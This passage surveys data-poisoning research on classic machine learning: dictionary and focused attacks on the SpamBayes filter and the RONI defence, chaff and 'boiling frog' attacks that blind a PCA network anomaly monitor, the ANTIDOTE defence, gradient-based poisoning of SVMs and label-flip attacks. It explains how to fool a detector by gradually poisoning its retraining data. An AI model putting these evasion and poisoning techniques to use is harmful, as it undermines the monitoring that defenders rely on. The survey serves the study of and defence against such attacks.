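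In the first trial, which used samples of 20 messages, RONI distinguished every dictionary message from ordinary spam. Adding a dictionary message reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, in a test set of 50 messages, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. The dissertation used samples of 100 and set the cut-off three standard deviations below the median effect of known clean messages, and RONI again caught every dictionary message.

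RONI also rejected about 3 per cent of clean mail. With no attack under way, the filter's accuracy on legitimate mail fell from 98 to 95 per cent, although its accuracy on spam rose from 80 to 87 per cent, perhaps because some ordinary spam is confusing to learn from. The defender must train and test several filters for every candidate message. RONI can also slow learning, because the first examples of a new kind of spam may look harmful when judged against old mail.

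The focused attack defeats RONI. Its damage falls on one future message that isn't in the trusted sample, so the test doesn't detect the loss. RONI removed 7 per cent of the attack messages when the attacker knew a tenth of the target's words and 25 per cent when the attacker knew all of them. Even then, SpamBayes classed only 21 per cent of the targets as legitimate. RONI judges messages one at a time, so an attacker might also get past it by splitting a dictionary across several messages, each less harmful than the whole. The tests used complete word lists, so they don't show whether this would work.

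The 2008 paper also tested a defence that reset the two thresholds after each round of training, without changing the training data. An attack that raises the scores of all mail may still leave spam scoring higher than legitimate mail, in which case new thresholds can separate them. The defence stopped SpamBayes from classing legitimate mail as spam, but almost all spam was classed as "unsure" once attack messages made up 1 per cent of the inbox.

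### A monitor that learns the directions of normal traffic

The same research group also attacked a network monitor trained on unlabeled data. The monitor is designed to detect sudden surges in traffic on a backbone network, which connects an internet provider's main sites. Such surges include denial-of-service attacks, in which an attacker floods a victim with traffic. The traffic from one site to another is called a flow, and a flow may cross several links. The monitor's data show only the total volume on each link, so a surge in one flow is easy to miss among the others.

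Lakhina, Crovella and Diot introduced the method in 2004. It relies on the fact that link volumes mostly rise and fall together. On Abilene, an American research network with 12 sites, each five-minute measurement consists of 54 link volumes, but four directions in this 54-dimensional space account for most of the variation. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds them. The first direction, v₁, is the unit vector along which the measurements vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to those before it. For a new measurement y, the monitor subtracts the mean μ and then whatever lies along the four directions, which leaves the residual

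r = (y − μ) − Σ [v_k·(y − μ)]v_k, for k = 1 to 4.

It raises an alarm if ‖r‖² exceeds a threshold. The monitor retrains every week.

Let a be the vector with a 1 for every link that a given flow crosses and a 0 for every other link. A flood of size δ on this flow adds δa to the measurement. The monitor subtracts any part of δa that lies along its four directions, so the attacker wants those directions to tilt towards a. PCA selects the directions of greatest variance, so the attacker spends the training week sending varying amounts of extra traffic, or chaff, along the flow that they later intend to flood. This targeted causative integrity attack makes the later flood look like normal variation.

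The timing of chaff strongly affects how much variance it adds. Suppose the traffic on a flow alternates between 10 units above its average and 10 units below, giving a variance of 100, and the attacker can add an average of 5 units of chaff. Adding a constant 5 units leaves the variance at 100. Adding 10 units half the time, at random, raises it to 125. Adding 10 units only when traffic is already high raises it to 225.

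### One week of poisoning

*ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) compares three attackers with different amounts of information. The uninformed attacker adds chaff at random. The locally informed attacker can read the current volume on the link where the chaff enters, and adds chaff only when this volume is above average, adding more the further above average it is. The globally informed attacker knows the traffic on every link, including future traffic, and can add chaff anywhere. The paper regards this last attacker as unrealistic and includes it to find the limits of the method. Even this attacker does best by adding chaff only along the flow that the flood will use.

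The researchers trained the monitor on a recorded week of Abilene traffic with chaff added, then simulated a flood on each of the 144 flows in each five-minute interval of the following week. Without poisoning, the monitor missed 3.67 per cent of the floods. When chaff raised the average traffic on the affected links by 10 per cent, it missed 28 per cent against the locally informed attacker and 38 per cent against the globally informed one. The globally informed attacker could get more than 90 per cent of floods through by raising traffic 30 per cent, but that much extra traffic would probably attract attention.

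Poisoning with 20 per cent added traffic was also enough to bring the monitor's trade-off between detections and false alarms close to that of random guessing, so an operator couldn't repair it by choosing another threshold. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) reports that keeping more than four directions doesn't help either. This earlier summary gives a rise from 4 to 24 per cent for the same 10 per cent of chaff, so the size of the effect depends somewhat on the set-up.

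With a 28 per cent chance of evasion, most floods still set off an alarm. Rubinstein and colleagues point out that the attacker can try again, but an operator who has just seen one flood on a flow is likely to be watching for another.

### The boiling frog

An attacker with more time can spread the poisoning over several rounds of retraining. Rubinstein and colleagues call this the boiling frog attack, after the folk tale that a frog will stay in water that heats up slowly. The attacker sends somewhat more chaff each week. At the end of the week, the operator discards the intervals that the current monitor flagged and trains the next monitor only on the rest of that week's data. Chaff that gets past one monitor makes the next more tolerant, much as the accepted points did in the attack on the centroid detector.

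When average traffic on the attacked links grew by 5 per cent a week, the monitor missed half of all floods after three weeks. With 15 per cent growth, it missed more than 70 per cent. Discarding flagged intervals did little to stop this. At growth rates of 5 per cent or less, the monitor rejected only about 5 per cent of the chaff. At 15 per cent, it rejected much more at first, but the rejection rate fell to the same level after about a month.

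The main advantage of the slow attack is that it avoids a sudden jump in traffic, which makes it harder to notice. It doesn't necessarily need much less traffic in the end. Three weeks of 5 per cent growth compound to about 16 per cent, while the one-week attack needed about 18 per cent to reach the same rate of evasion.

A larger problem with comparing the two is that the boiling frog experiments used synthetic traffic. Rubinstein and colleagues had six months of Abilene recordings, but the traffic changed so much over time that PCA didn't work consistently from one week to the next, even without an attacker. They therefore generated artificial weeks with the same daily cycles and noise as one real week but no long-term change. They argue that stable traffic is the easy case for the monitor, so a successful attack there is strong evidence of a flaw. This is a fair criticism of PCA, but it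 doesn't show how many weeks an attacker would need on a real network, where ordinary changes in traffic could hide the chaff or undo its effect.

Other systems share this weakness with PCA. *The Frog-Boiling Attack* (Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues, 2012; first presented in 2009) uses the same image for an attack on network coordinate systems, which estimate the delay between computers by giving each one a position in an imaginary space.

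### A more robust monitor

A few extreme measurements can easily tilt PCA because variance depends on squared distances. The defence by Rubinstein and colleagues, also called ANTIDOTE, instead measures spread by the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the data points from their median. For the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, this is 1. If the 5 becomes 500, it is still 1, while the standard deviation rises from 1.6 to 222. ANTIDOTE looks for the directions along which the median absolute deviation is largest, using PCA-GRID, an algorithm that Croux and colleagues published in 2007. Because there is no efficient way to find the exact best directions, PCA-GRID searches a grid of angles and refines the best candidate. ANTIDOTE also centres the data on a kind of median instead of the mean.

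The alarm threshold also had to change, because the original formula assumes that residuals follow a normal distribution, and real residuals include far more large values. The formula would have set the threshold much too low for PCA-GRID's residuals and flagged a lot of normal traffic. ANTIDOTE fits a Laplace distribution, which allows for more large values, and estimates its centre and width from medians so that chaff can't easily shift the threshold either.

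With 10 per cent chaff from the locally informed attacker, ANTIDOTE's detection performance fell only slightly, while the original monitor's fell sharply. The two performed about equally well on clean data, so the protection caused almost no loss of accuracy on this network. A decade later, *Integrity Attack Case Study* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) still described ANTIDOTE as resilient to poisoning.

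This protection is limited, because the median absolute deviation tolerates arbitrary values in at most half of the data. An attacker who can alter more than half of the training intervals can move it to any value, and one who alters fewer can still shift it by a bounded amount. ANTIDOTE therefore works best against occasional large bursts of chaff, which are also the easiest way to fool ordinary PCA. Its insensitivity to rare bursts could be a disadvantage on networks where legitimate traffic also comes in rare bursts, since the model may not learn them as normal.

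### Recorded data and deployed filters

None of these experiments attacked a live system. In the spam tests, the researchers drew messages at random from an archive, so the vocabulary didn't change between training and testing as it would in a real inbox. They also tested only SpamBayes, whereas SpamAssassin combines a similar learner with hand-written rules. Nelson and colleagues explicitly set aside the possibility that somebody might check the training data and delete messages consisting of an entire dictionary. In the network tests, the researchers simulated a flood by replacing a single number in a table of recorded traffic, with no operator present who might investigate the increase. The experiments therefore measure how the learner responds once the poisoned data are in the training set, but not how often an attacker could get them there unnoticed.

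There is little evidence of poisoning attacks in real inboxes. Nelson reprints four messages his colleagues received between 2006 and 2010, none of which contains an advertisement or a link to one. One from July 2007 is a list of words such as "brocade", "asphyxiate" and "conjuncture". A filter trained on it as spam would probably treat those words as signs of spam, as in a dictionary attack. Nelson calls the messages strong evidence that someone may have been attacking the filter, but nobody identified the senders or measured any effect on it. A faulty spam program that left out its sales pitch could have produced the same text. Nelson also notes that his colleagues didn't receive enough of these messages to poison a large commercial service such as Gmail or Hotmail, and that it was unclear how those services protected themselves. Most of the attacks spammers were known to use at the time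 were exploratory.

The research reached people who used SpamBayes. In April 2008, Mason (2008) drew attention to the attacks in *interesting paper*, a message to the filter's public mailing list, and suggested that RONI might be worth implementing. Van Gasse (2008) replied, in a message also titled *interesting paper*, that he thought he was already doing something similar, intuitively, on the few occasions when he trained the filter by hand.

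## The crafted training point that misleads a support vector machine

The dictionary attack on SpamBayes is easy to design because the filter scores each word almost independently. Designing an attack on an SVM is harder because a single optimisation sets the weights of all the training points, so adding one point can change the weights of many others. In 2012, Biggio and colleagues worked out how to predict these changes and used this to search for the most harmful point to add. Their attack is indiscriminate, since it aims to raise the error rate on new data in general.

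### What the attacker maximises

The attacker adds a point x_c with label y_c to the training set. They fix the label in advance and search only over positions. Biggio and colleagues call the class whose label the point carries the attacking class, and the other one the attacked class. To measure damage, the attacker draws a separate validation set from the same distribution as the honest data and maximises the total hinge loss on it,

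L(x_c) = Σ max(0, 1 − y_k f(x_k)),

where the sum runs over the validation points and f is the SVM trained on the honest data plus x_c. Every new position of x_c gives a different f, so each evaluation of L requires solving the training problem again. This makes it a bilevel problem, in which one optimisation contains another.

The attacker wants a high error rate, but the number of errors changes in jumps, so a search has no slope to follow. The attack therefore uses the hinge loss, which has a slope almost everywhere. It measures this loss on a validation set separate from the training set because the attacker wants the SVM to fail on data it wasn't trained on.

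The attacker knows the learning algorithm and the entire training set, so they can train a copy of the SVM. Biggio and colleagues say it is generally unrealistic to assume this knowledge, and they present the attack as a worst-case analysis. They suggest that a real attacker could collect a substitute training set from the same distribution.

### From incremental training to a gradient

The mathematics comes from the incremental training method in Cauwenberghs and Poggio's *Incremental and Decremental Support Vector Machine Learning*. They start a new training point at a weight of zero and raise it gradually, adjusting b and the weights of the margin support vectors so that the KKT conditions keep holding for every earlier point. The process ends when the new point reaches the edge of the margin or its weight reaches C. It also works in reverse, and they used it to remove training points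 one by one and check whether the SVM would still classify each removed point correctly.

Cauwenberghs and Poggio leave the new point where it is and change its weight. The attack changes the point's position and asks how the same balance responds. Write Q_ij for y_i y_j K(x_i, x_j), and let

g_i = y_i f(x_i) − 1 = Σ Q_ij α_j + y_i b − 1.

This quantity is zero for a margin support vector, negative for an error support vector and positive for a reserve point. Now move the attack point slightly along one coordinate, and let a prime (′) denote the resulting rate of change. Error support vectors keep their weight of C and reserve points keep their weight of zero. Only b and the weights of the margin support vectors can respond, and they must respond in a way that keeps the conditions true:

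Σ Q_is α′_s + α_c Q′_ic + y_i b′ = 0 for every margin support vector i,

Σ y_s α′_s = 0.

Both sums run over the margin support vectors s. If there are 20 of them, these are 21 linear equations in 21 unknowns. The matrix of the system doesn't involve the attack point, so the attacker can invert it once and use it for every coordinate. The solution gives the effect on any validation point,

g′_k = Σ Q_ks α′_s + α_c Q′_kc + y_k b′,

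and the slope of the attacker's objective,

L′ = −Σ g′_k, summed over the validation points with g_k < 0.

The middle term of g′_k is the direct effect of the attack point, and the other two describe how the rest of the SVM adjusts to it. All three terms are proportional to α_c, so the slope is zero if the attack point becomes a reserve point. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) add in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* that α_c is larger when the SVM is weakly regularised, which makes the SVM more sensitive to poisoning.

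In a linear SVM, as long as no point changes group, f must stay at exactly +1 or −1 at every margin support vector. The attacker can therefore change f only away from the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat surface that passes through those points. Cauwenberghs and Poggio give a similar geometric interpretation of their own method. The further a training point lies from that surface, the more its removal affects how the SVM classifies it.

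The equations hold only while every point stays in its group. A margin support vector drops out of the system if its weight falls to zero or rises to C, and a reserve point or an error support vector joins if it reaches the edge of the margin. Either change can alter the slope abruptly. Incremental training handles this by calculating how far the new point's weight can rise before the first change of group, then updating the system and continuing. Biggio and colleagues found it difficult to calculate the corresponding limit for a moving point, so they move the point in many very small steps.

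The equations are exact if the attack point is an error support vector, so that its weight stays at C. If it lies on the edge of the margin, its own condition contributes terms that the published derivation leaves out. The SVM also needs at least one margin support vector. Laskov, Gehl and colleagues (2006) point out in *Incremental Support Vector Learning* that without one, the matrix shrinks to a single zero and has no inverse. During training, they shift b until some point reaches the margin. Biggio and Demontis's implementation of the attack, *CAttackPoisoningSVM*, keeps only the direct term when there are no margin support vectors.

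### An example with four points

In a small example of the attack, a linear SVM with C = 1 is trained on a negative point at (−1, 0) and two positive points, both at (1, 0). The trained classifier is f(x) = x₁, where x₁ is the horizontal coordinate, so its boundary is the vertical axis. The attacker adds a point with a negative label at (1, p) and can choose the height p.

At p = 0 the attack point is a copy of a positive point with its label flipped. Suppose first that it is an error support vector with weight 1. The honest points lie on the edge of the margin, which requires f(−1, 0) = −1 and f(1, 0) = 1. These two equations give w₁ = 1 and b = 0. The vector w is the sum of α_i y_i x_i, and only the attack point has a vertical coordinate, so w₂ = −p. The solution is

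w = (1, −p), b = 0.

The weights must also balance. The negative honest point gets ½ and the two positive ones get ¾ each, all between 0 and C. The example has two positive honest points because a single one would need a weight of 1.5, which is more than C.

The assumption that the attack point is an error support vector holds for p < √2. At the attack point f = 1 − p², so with its negative label y_c f(x_c) = p² − 1, which must be below 1. When p exceeds √2, the point moves to the edge of the margin, where f(1, p) must equal −1. Then w₂ = −2/p, and the attack point's weight is 2/p².

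| Height p | w | Tilt of the boundary | Weight of the attack point | Group of the attack point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 0° | 1 | Error |
| 0.5 | (1, −0.5) | 27° | 1 | Error |
| 1 | (1, −1) | 45° | 1 | Error |
| √2 | (1, −1.41) | 55° | 1 | Changes here |
| 2 | (1, −1) | 45° | 0.5 | Margin |
| 4 | (1, −0.5) | 27° | 0.125 | Margin |

The plain label flip at p = 0 does not change the classifier, because the clean points take on more weight and cancel it. Raising the point to p = √2 tilts the boundary by 55 degrees. Raising it further weakens the attack, because the SVM can then fit the attack point with a smaller tilt.

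The slope of the loss at one value of p does not show that the loss will fall at larger values. Suppose the validation set contains a positive point at (1, 1). Its hinge loss is p for p up to √2 and 2/p after that. At p = 1, the loss and its slope are both 1. An attacker who relied on that slope and jumped to p = 4 would reduce the loss to 0.5.

The attack works so well here because all the honest points lie on one horizontal line, with none above or below it to limit the boundary's tilt. If the honest points were instead positive at (1, 1) and (1, −1) and negative at (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), the attack point would have no effect until p exceeded 1, and at p = √2 it would tilt the boundary by only 22.5 degrees. Adding copies of the original honest points would not have reduced the tilt.

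### A missing minus sign

The 2012 paper's final formula for the gradient, equation 10, has the wrong sign. Equation 1 defines the loss as the sum of max(0, −g_k), so the gradient must be minus the sum of the g′_k, but equation 10 omits the minus sign.

The example confirms this. For the validation point at (1, 1), the direct term is −1, and the other terms are zero because the honest points have no vertical coordinate. The printed formula therefore gives a slope of −1, but the loss is p, so its actual slope is +1. An attacker who followed the formula would move the point back down to p = 0, where it is harmless.

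Equation 10 also sums over all validation points instead of only those with a positive loss. For example, a second positive validation point at (1, −1) has no loss when p is above zero, but it contributes +1 to the printed sum and cancels the first point's contribution, so the formula gives a slope of zero. This second omission is only notational, since the paper says earlier that points without loss don't count.

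*Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) describes the attack at greater length and repeats the formula unchanged. Demontis and colleagues give the formula with the minus sign and the restricted sum, and Biggio and Demontis use that version in their code. The error was probably only in the printed formula, because the loss did rise in the 2012 experiments. The error matters mainly to anyone who implements the attack from the paper.

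Because the example has two identical positive points, the SVM can shift weight from one to the other without changing f, so the equations have no unique solution and the matrix has no inverse. The code therefore adds a billionth to each diagonal entry before inverting the matrix.

### The search, step by step

The complete attack is a gradient ascent with retraining at each step.

1. Train the SVM on the honest data.
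2. Copy a point from the attacked class and flip its label. This is the first attack point.
3. Add the attack point to the training data and update the SVM with the incremental method.
4. Compute the gradient of the validation loss.
5. Move the attack point a small fixed distance in the direction of the gradient.
6. Repeat from step 3 until the loss stops rising by more than a set threshold.

If the starting point lies too close to the attacking class's region, it can become a reserve point during the search, which then stalls. Gradient methods often try several step lengths and keep the best, but here each trial would require another update of the SVM, and long steps make that update require more computation. Biggio and colleagues note in the 2014 version that an attacker can also retrain the SVM from scratch at every step if the data set is small enough.

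The kernel enters the gradient only through the derivative of K(x_i, x_c) with respect to the attack point. For the linear kernel this is simply x_i. For the RBF kernel it is

γ K(x_i, x_c)(x_i − x_c).

The attack works with any differentiable kernel, so it searches over actual inputs, such as images. Kloft and Laskov's attack on kernel detectors instead finds its best point in the feature space.

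With the RBF kernel, an attack point far from all the data hardly affects how the classifier behaves near the data, so the best position is somewhere close to them. With the linear kernel, the loss may keep rising as the point moves outward. Biggio and colleagues call this error surface unbounded and stop the search when the point gets too far from the training data.

The damage is bounded even though the region is unbounded. Setting w = 0 and b = 0 always gives a training objective of CN, where N is the number of training points. The optimal solution can't have a higher objective, so ½‖w‖² never exceeds CN, and a similar argument limits b. The loss on a given validation set therefore stays finite however far away the attack point is. This limit is too loose to reassure a defender because it grows with the size of the training set.

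### Two-dimensional data

The first experiment used artificial data that can be plotted. Each class followed a Gaussian distribution with variance 0.6 in both directions, centred on (−1.5, 0) for the negative class and (1.5, 0) for the positive class. The training set had 25 points per class and the validation set had 500. The SVM was trained with C = 1. The attack point started as a positive point with its label flipped to negative.

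Biggio and colleagues also trained an SVM for every position of the attack point in a square around the data. They mapped the resulting hinge loss and error rate separately, and could trace the path of the search on these maps. The two maps looked alike, which supports using hinge loss as a substitute for the error rate.

With the RBF kernel, the search reached a good local maximum of the loss, which also had the highest error rate on the map. With the linear kernel, it ended at a corner of the permitted square, which extended from −4 to 4 in each direction. That corner is more than five standard deviations from the centre of either class, so a defender who looked for outliers would easily find the point. The size of the square, which the researchers chose, limited the attack's strength in this experiment.

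According to the paper's summary, the method "reliably identifies good local maxima". The plots are weak evidence for this because they show only one path for each kernel.

### Handwritten digits

The main experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each image has 28 × 28 pixels, giving 784 features between 0 and 1. Biggio and colleagues trained linear SVMs to tell 7 from 1, 9 from 8, and 4 from 0. For each pair, they drew 100 training images and 500 validation images at random and set C to 1. They measured the final error on MNIST's separate test images.

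In the runs shown, a single attack image raised the error rate from 2–5 per cent to 15–20 per cent. The attack also made each image look recognisably more like the digit named by its false label. The lower part of a 7 labelled as a 1 straightened until it resembled a 1, the bottom of a 9 labelled as an 8 became rounder, and a 4 labelled as a 0 acquired a ring of noise around it.

One image in 101 can do this partly because the training set is so small. MNIST has roughly 6,000 training images per digit, but the experiment used 100 for both digits together. One hundred points can constrain a linear classifier along at most 99 of the 784 directions in the image space. Many of the remaining directions are irrelevant because they involve pixels that are almost always blank, but the attacker needs only one that affects new images. A larger training set would constrain more of them, as the four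 spread-out points did in the small example. The 2012 paper doesn't test larger sets, so its results can't be extrapolated to a system that learns from thousands of examples.

The single-image results are also the best of five searches from different starting images, as Biggio and colleagues explain in the 2014 version. An attacker who knows the training data could do the same, so the results fairly represent the attack's potential, though not its typical effect. The need for restarts shows that the outcome depends heavily on the starting image.

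A second experiment gives a better idea of the attack's average effect. The researchers added attack images one after another, all with the same label and without restarts, and averaged the results over runs with different random training and validation sets. The error rate rose steadily as they added images, but reaching 15 to 20 per cent took at least four to six images (4 to 6 per cent of the training data) instead of one. Results varied widely between runs, which the researchers attribute to the small training and validation sets.

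The experiments also compare the attack with random label noise. The search starts from an ordinary image with its label flipped, so the initial error rates of 2 to 5 per cent already include the effect of one random flip. The label and the number of added images then stay the same, so in the runs shown the rise to 15 or 20 per cent is due to the change in the pixels.

The comparison with random label flips doesn't show whether the optimised image does more damage than a well-chosen flip. The optimised image is the best of five, while each flip is only the starting point of its own run. An attacker could also search for the most damaging label to flip, as later label-flip attacks do, which would be a stronger baseline than a random choice. For several images at once, the results include the error under the attack but no corresponding curve for random flips, so they don't establish how much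 of the damage at 5 per cent contamination comes from the optimisation and how much from the false labels.

The 2014 evaluation tests poisoning on the same Gaussian data and three pairs of digits. Its experiments with malicious PDF files are exploratory attacks on a trained classifier rather than poisoning. Its main additions on poisoning are information about restarts and an explicit box constraint, which keeps each feature between a lower and an upper limit. If a step takes the attack point outside the box, the algorithm moves it back to the edge. For images, this keeps every pixel's brightness within the valid range.

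### What the attacker has to know and control

Biggio and colleagues list several limits of their method, the first being that it assumes the attacker knows all the training data. In the 2014 version, they argue that a substitute set may be easy to obtain in some settings, for example by listening to network traffic, but they leave testing this to future work. Their exploratory attacks on PDF classifiers did almost as well with a substitute classifier trained on 100 samples. That result may not carry over to poisoning, because the computed point depends on which honest points are margin support vectors, and these differ from sample to sample. Demontis and colleagues consider it much harder to transfer an attack that raises the overall error rate than one that changes the predictions for a few chosen inputs.

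The 2014 version also presents the full-knowledge attack as a way to compute the maximum error rate that an attacker can cause, but the algorithm doesn't achieve this because it finds local maxima and optimises multiple attack points one at a time. Optimising the points together or choosing better starting points might do more harm, and the researchers name both as open problems. The measured error rates are therefore lower bounds on what a fully informed attacker could achieve, so a defender can use them to show that an SVM is vulnerable but not that it is safe.

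Another serious limit is that the attack depends on a wrong label. It needs an image of a 7 to enter the training set as a 1, but a person labeling the images would probably reject that label. Spammers face the same obstacle when users label the mail. The method would need further constraints to ensure that the attack point gets the intended label.

How much this matters depends on who assigns the labels. The attack uses a single label throughout, so the attacker only needs to predict the label, not choose it. This is possible if a system labels everything caught in a honeypot as malicious. The attacker could start with a harmless file, use the gradient to modify it and leave it in the honeypot, where the defender's own system would automatically label it malicious. If people labelled the data carefully, the attacker would have to find points that look malicious to a person and still distort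 the classifier. The digit experiments don't show whether such points exist.

The 2014 version also raises the possibility of changing the SVM's loss function. The hinge loss puts no limit on the penalty for a single point. A bounded loss such as the ramp loss, which stops growing beyond a certain value, limits how much one point can influence the model. Training then becomes a non-convex problem, which takes more computation.

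### From features back to real objects

The search produces a list of feature values, but an attacker has to submit an image, a file or a message. MNIST digits are an unusually favourable test case because each feature is the brightness of one pixel, so the list of values is already an image.

PDF files are harder to manipulate. The classifier in the 2014 exploratory experiments counts how often each of about 100 keywords occurs in a file. An attacker can easily insert objects, and with them new keywords, because the format allows additions to an existing file, but removing an object may corrupt the file. The researchers therefore allowed counts to go up but never down. A poisoning attack on the same classifier would face the same rule, and it would also have to round each count to a whole number. The attacker would have to ignore any part of the gradient that would lower a count. Even when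 counts could only go up, the exploratory attack almost always got past a linear SVM after 5 to 10 additions, so one-way changes can be enough for an attacker, at least in that setting.

Some features can't be set independently. If a classifier counts short strings of characters, changing one character alters several overlapping strings at once, and many combinations of counts correspond to no text. Kloft and Laskov had this problem with web requests and avoided it by joining pieces of legitimate ones. Email can pose a similar problem when a filter normalises or otherwise transforms its features in ways that have no smooth inverse. Biggio and colleagues left this inverse problem open in 2012.

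Two years later they suggested an approach to this problem. The attacker keeps a real object throughout the search and modifies it at each step so that its features come as close as possible to the next computed point. This keeps the search close to something that exists. But each step loses part of the computed gain, and an SVM's response can change abruptly when a point changes group, so small mismatches could matter. The 2014 evaluation proposes this method in its discussion of exploratory attacks and doesn't try it on poisoning.

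## Poisoning as a two-level optimisation problem

The 2012 attack on the SVM is one case of a more general problem. Let D be the training data after the attacker has tampered with it, θ the model's parameters, L the quantity that training minimises, and A the attacker's objective. The attacker wants to

maximise A(θ̂) over every D within the attacker's reach,

subject to θ̂ = the θ that minimises L(D, θ).

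The attacker chooses the data in order to influence the model, and the data affect the model only through the training in the second line. In the 2012 attack, D is the honest data plus one point with a fixed label, and A is the hinge loss on a validation set.

*Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners* (Mei and Zhu, 2015) sets out this two-level form for a broad family of learners. The attacker minimises the sum of two terms, one measuring how far the trained model is from what the attacker wants and the other measuring how much the attacker has changed the original data. This covers both an attacker who wants a particular wrong model and one who wants to go unnoticed.

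Two-level (bilevel) problems are NP-hard in general, so nobody knows an efficient method for solving all of them. An attacker's success depends on what they can change and on how smoothly the model responds to those changes.

### Choosing which labels to flip

Suppose the attacker can't change the inputs but can change up to m labels. *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2015) gives realistic examples. A spammer with an account on a collaborative spam filter can label messages, and PDFRate, an online detector of malicious PDF files, asked its users to confirm or correct its verdicts.

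Labels can't be changed by small amounts, so the attacker has no gradient to follow. With 200 training points and 20 flips, there are about 1.6 × 10²⁷ possible choices, and checking each one means training an SVM. Testing flips one at a time and combining the best 20 is unreliable, because a single flip may have no effect, as in the four-point example, while several flips in the same region can together move the boundary.

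Biggio and colleagues studied this attack in 2011, a year before their gradient attack. Their method draws many random sets of flips and keeps the set that causes the highest test error. It is more likely to draw points that the clean SVM classifies confidently, most of which are reserve points that become support vectors when flipped. It is also more likely to draw positive points on one side of a random boundary and negative points on the other, so that the flips all rotate the SVM's boundary in the same direction.

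They also proposed a defence, which *Defending Distributed Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) summarises. It assumes that each label has flipped independently with probability μ and builds this probability into the kernel matrix. The SVM's dual problem depends on the labels through the terms Q_ij = y_i y_j K(x_i, x_j). Independent flips shrink the expected product of two different labels by a factor s = (1 − 2μ)², but the product of a label with itself is always 1. With expected values in place of the original terms, the quadratic part of the dual objective becomes

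½ s ΣΣ α_i α_j Q_ij + ½ (1 − s) Σ α_i² K(x_i, x_i).

The second term penalises large individual weights, so the SVM spreads its weight over more support vectors and depends less on any one label. At μ = 0.1, s is 0.64. The correction suits random mistakes better than attacks, because an attacker looks for flips that reinforce each other, so the flips aren't independent.

In 2012, Xiao, Xiao and Eckert published another method, ALFA (adversarial label flip attack). It looks for flipped labels that the original classifier fits badly but a new classifier could fit well, so that training on them appears normal. ALFA alternates between training a new SVM with the current flips and choosing the flips again with that SVM held fixed. To keep the second step easy, it allows partial flips, and at the end it fully flips the m points with the highest flip values.

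Xiao and colleagues compared ALFA with three other methods. The first lets labels take values between −1 and +1 and follows a gradient, which they derive from the KKT conditions in the same way as the 2012 attack. The second revises the 2011 method to find the set of flips that tilts the boundary most. The printed formula maximises the cosine of the tilt angle, which would favour flips that don't tilt the boundary, so they evidently meant to maximise the angle itself. The third starts from single flips and grows them into clusters, changing one label at a time and discarding the worst clusters.

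They tested the methods on two artificial two-dimensional data sets, one separable by a straight line and the other by a parabola. The attacker flipped 20 of 200 training labels, and the table gives the error on 800 test points.

| Flips chosen by | Linear kernel, straight boundary | RBF kernel, straight boundary | RBF kernel, curved boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.5% |
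| Chance (best of ten draws) | 5.5% | 5.5% | 5.9% |
| Greatest distance from the boundary | 4.9% | 2.4% | 2.9% |
| Least distance from the boundary | 4.1% | 6.3% | 6.0% |
| ALFA | 4.9% | 10.4% | 14.6% |
| Gradient on continuous labels | 8.0% | 14.5% | 13.1% |
| Boundary tilt | 5.1% | 16.4% | 8.6% |
| Clusters | 10.0% | 11.9% | 21.8% |

The attack did more damage to the RBF kernel than to the linear one, although earlier work in robust statistics had recommended bounded kernels such as the RBF as protection against altered training data. A bounded kernel limits what an attacker gains from placing a point far away, but here the attacker uses points already in the data. A curved boundary can also bend around a group of flipped points, whereas a straight one can only shift or tilt.

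No method is best in every column, and with the linear kernel ALFA did slightly worse than the best of ten random draws. The true worst case could therefore be higher than any figure in the table. Each column also comes from a single training set, so small differences mean little.

On five real data sets of 500 samples each, the four methods approached 50 per cent error when they flipped 20 per cent of the labels, while the simple strategies barely reached 30 per cent. The attacker in these tests knows all the training data and can flip any label equally easily. Twenty per cent is also a large share of the labels, and someone with one account on a spam filter can relabel only some of the mail.

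Some other discrete attacks are easier to solve. In *Some Submodular Data-Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learners* (2015), Mei and Zhu identify a family of NP-hard attacks with diminishing returns, meaning that each change adds less as the attacker makes more of them. An attacker who picks the best remaining change at every step then has a guarantee on the quality of the result. Label flips against an SVM may not have diminishing returns, because a second flip can do more damage than the first.

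### Replacing training with its optimality conditions

When the attacker changes continuous quantities, such as the features of a training point, there are slopes to follow again. Mei and Zhu replace the training problem with its KKT conditions, so the two-level problem becomes a single problem with equations as constraints. For a learner with no limits on its parameters, such as logistic regression, the conditions say only that the gradient of L is zero at the trained model:

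∇_θ L(D, θ̂) = 0.

Let x be one number in the training data that the attacker can change. After a small change in x, retraining has to bring the gradient back to zero. The direct effect of x on the gradient and the effect of the model's response must therefore cancel:

M + H · (dθ̂/dx) = 0.

Here M is the rate at which the gradient changes with x while θ stays fixed. H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of L with respect to θ. Solving for the response and applying the chain rule gives

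dθ̂/dx = −H⁻¹M and dA/dx = −∇_θA · H⁻¹M.

By the implicit function theorem, θ̂ is a smooth function of x near the current solution if the conditions are continuously differentiable and H is invertible. For a learner that averages n numbers, L is ½Σ(x_i − θ)², so H is n, M is −1 and the response is 1/n. An attack point moved the centroid detector by the same factor.

Convexity matters because a zero gradient identifies the trained model only if L has no other flat points. Take the non-convex loss θ⁴ − 2θ² − xθ. At x = 0, its gradient is zero at θ = −1, 0 and 1, but θ = 0 is a local maximum that training would avoid. The lowest loss is near θ = −1 if x is slightly negative and near θ = 1 if x is slightly positive, so the best model jumps by 2 as x passes zero. The formula, however, gives a slope of only about 1/8 on either side. A strictly convex loss has just one minimum, so the model can't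 jump in this way. A positive definite H also ensures that its inverse exists.

Mei and Zhu applied the method to three learners. For the SVM, they used data on 1,600 wines with 11 features each and tried to make alcohol content look like the only feature that matters for quality. The attack reached the target model with an effort of 370, measured by the squared changes to the features, while a simpler method that moved each wine separately needed 515. For logistic regression, they made a spam classifier ignore the word "credit" with an effort of 232, compared with 390 for deleting the word from the data. These attackers could edit every training example, so the results are little evidence of what an attacker could do by adding only a few.

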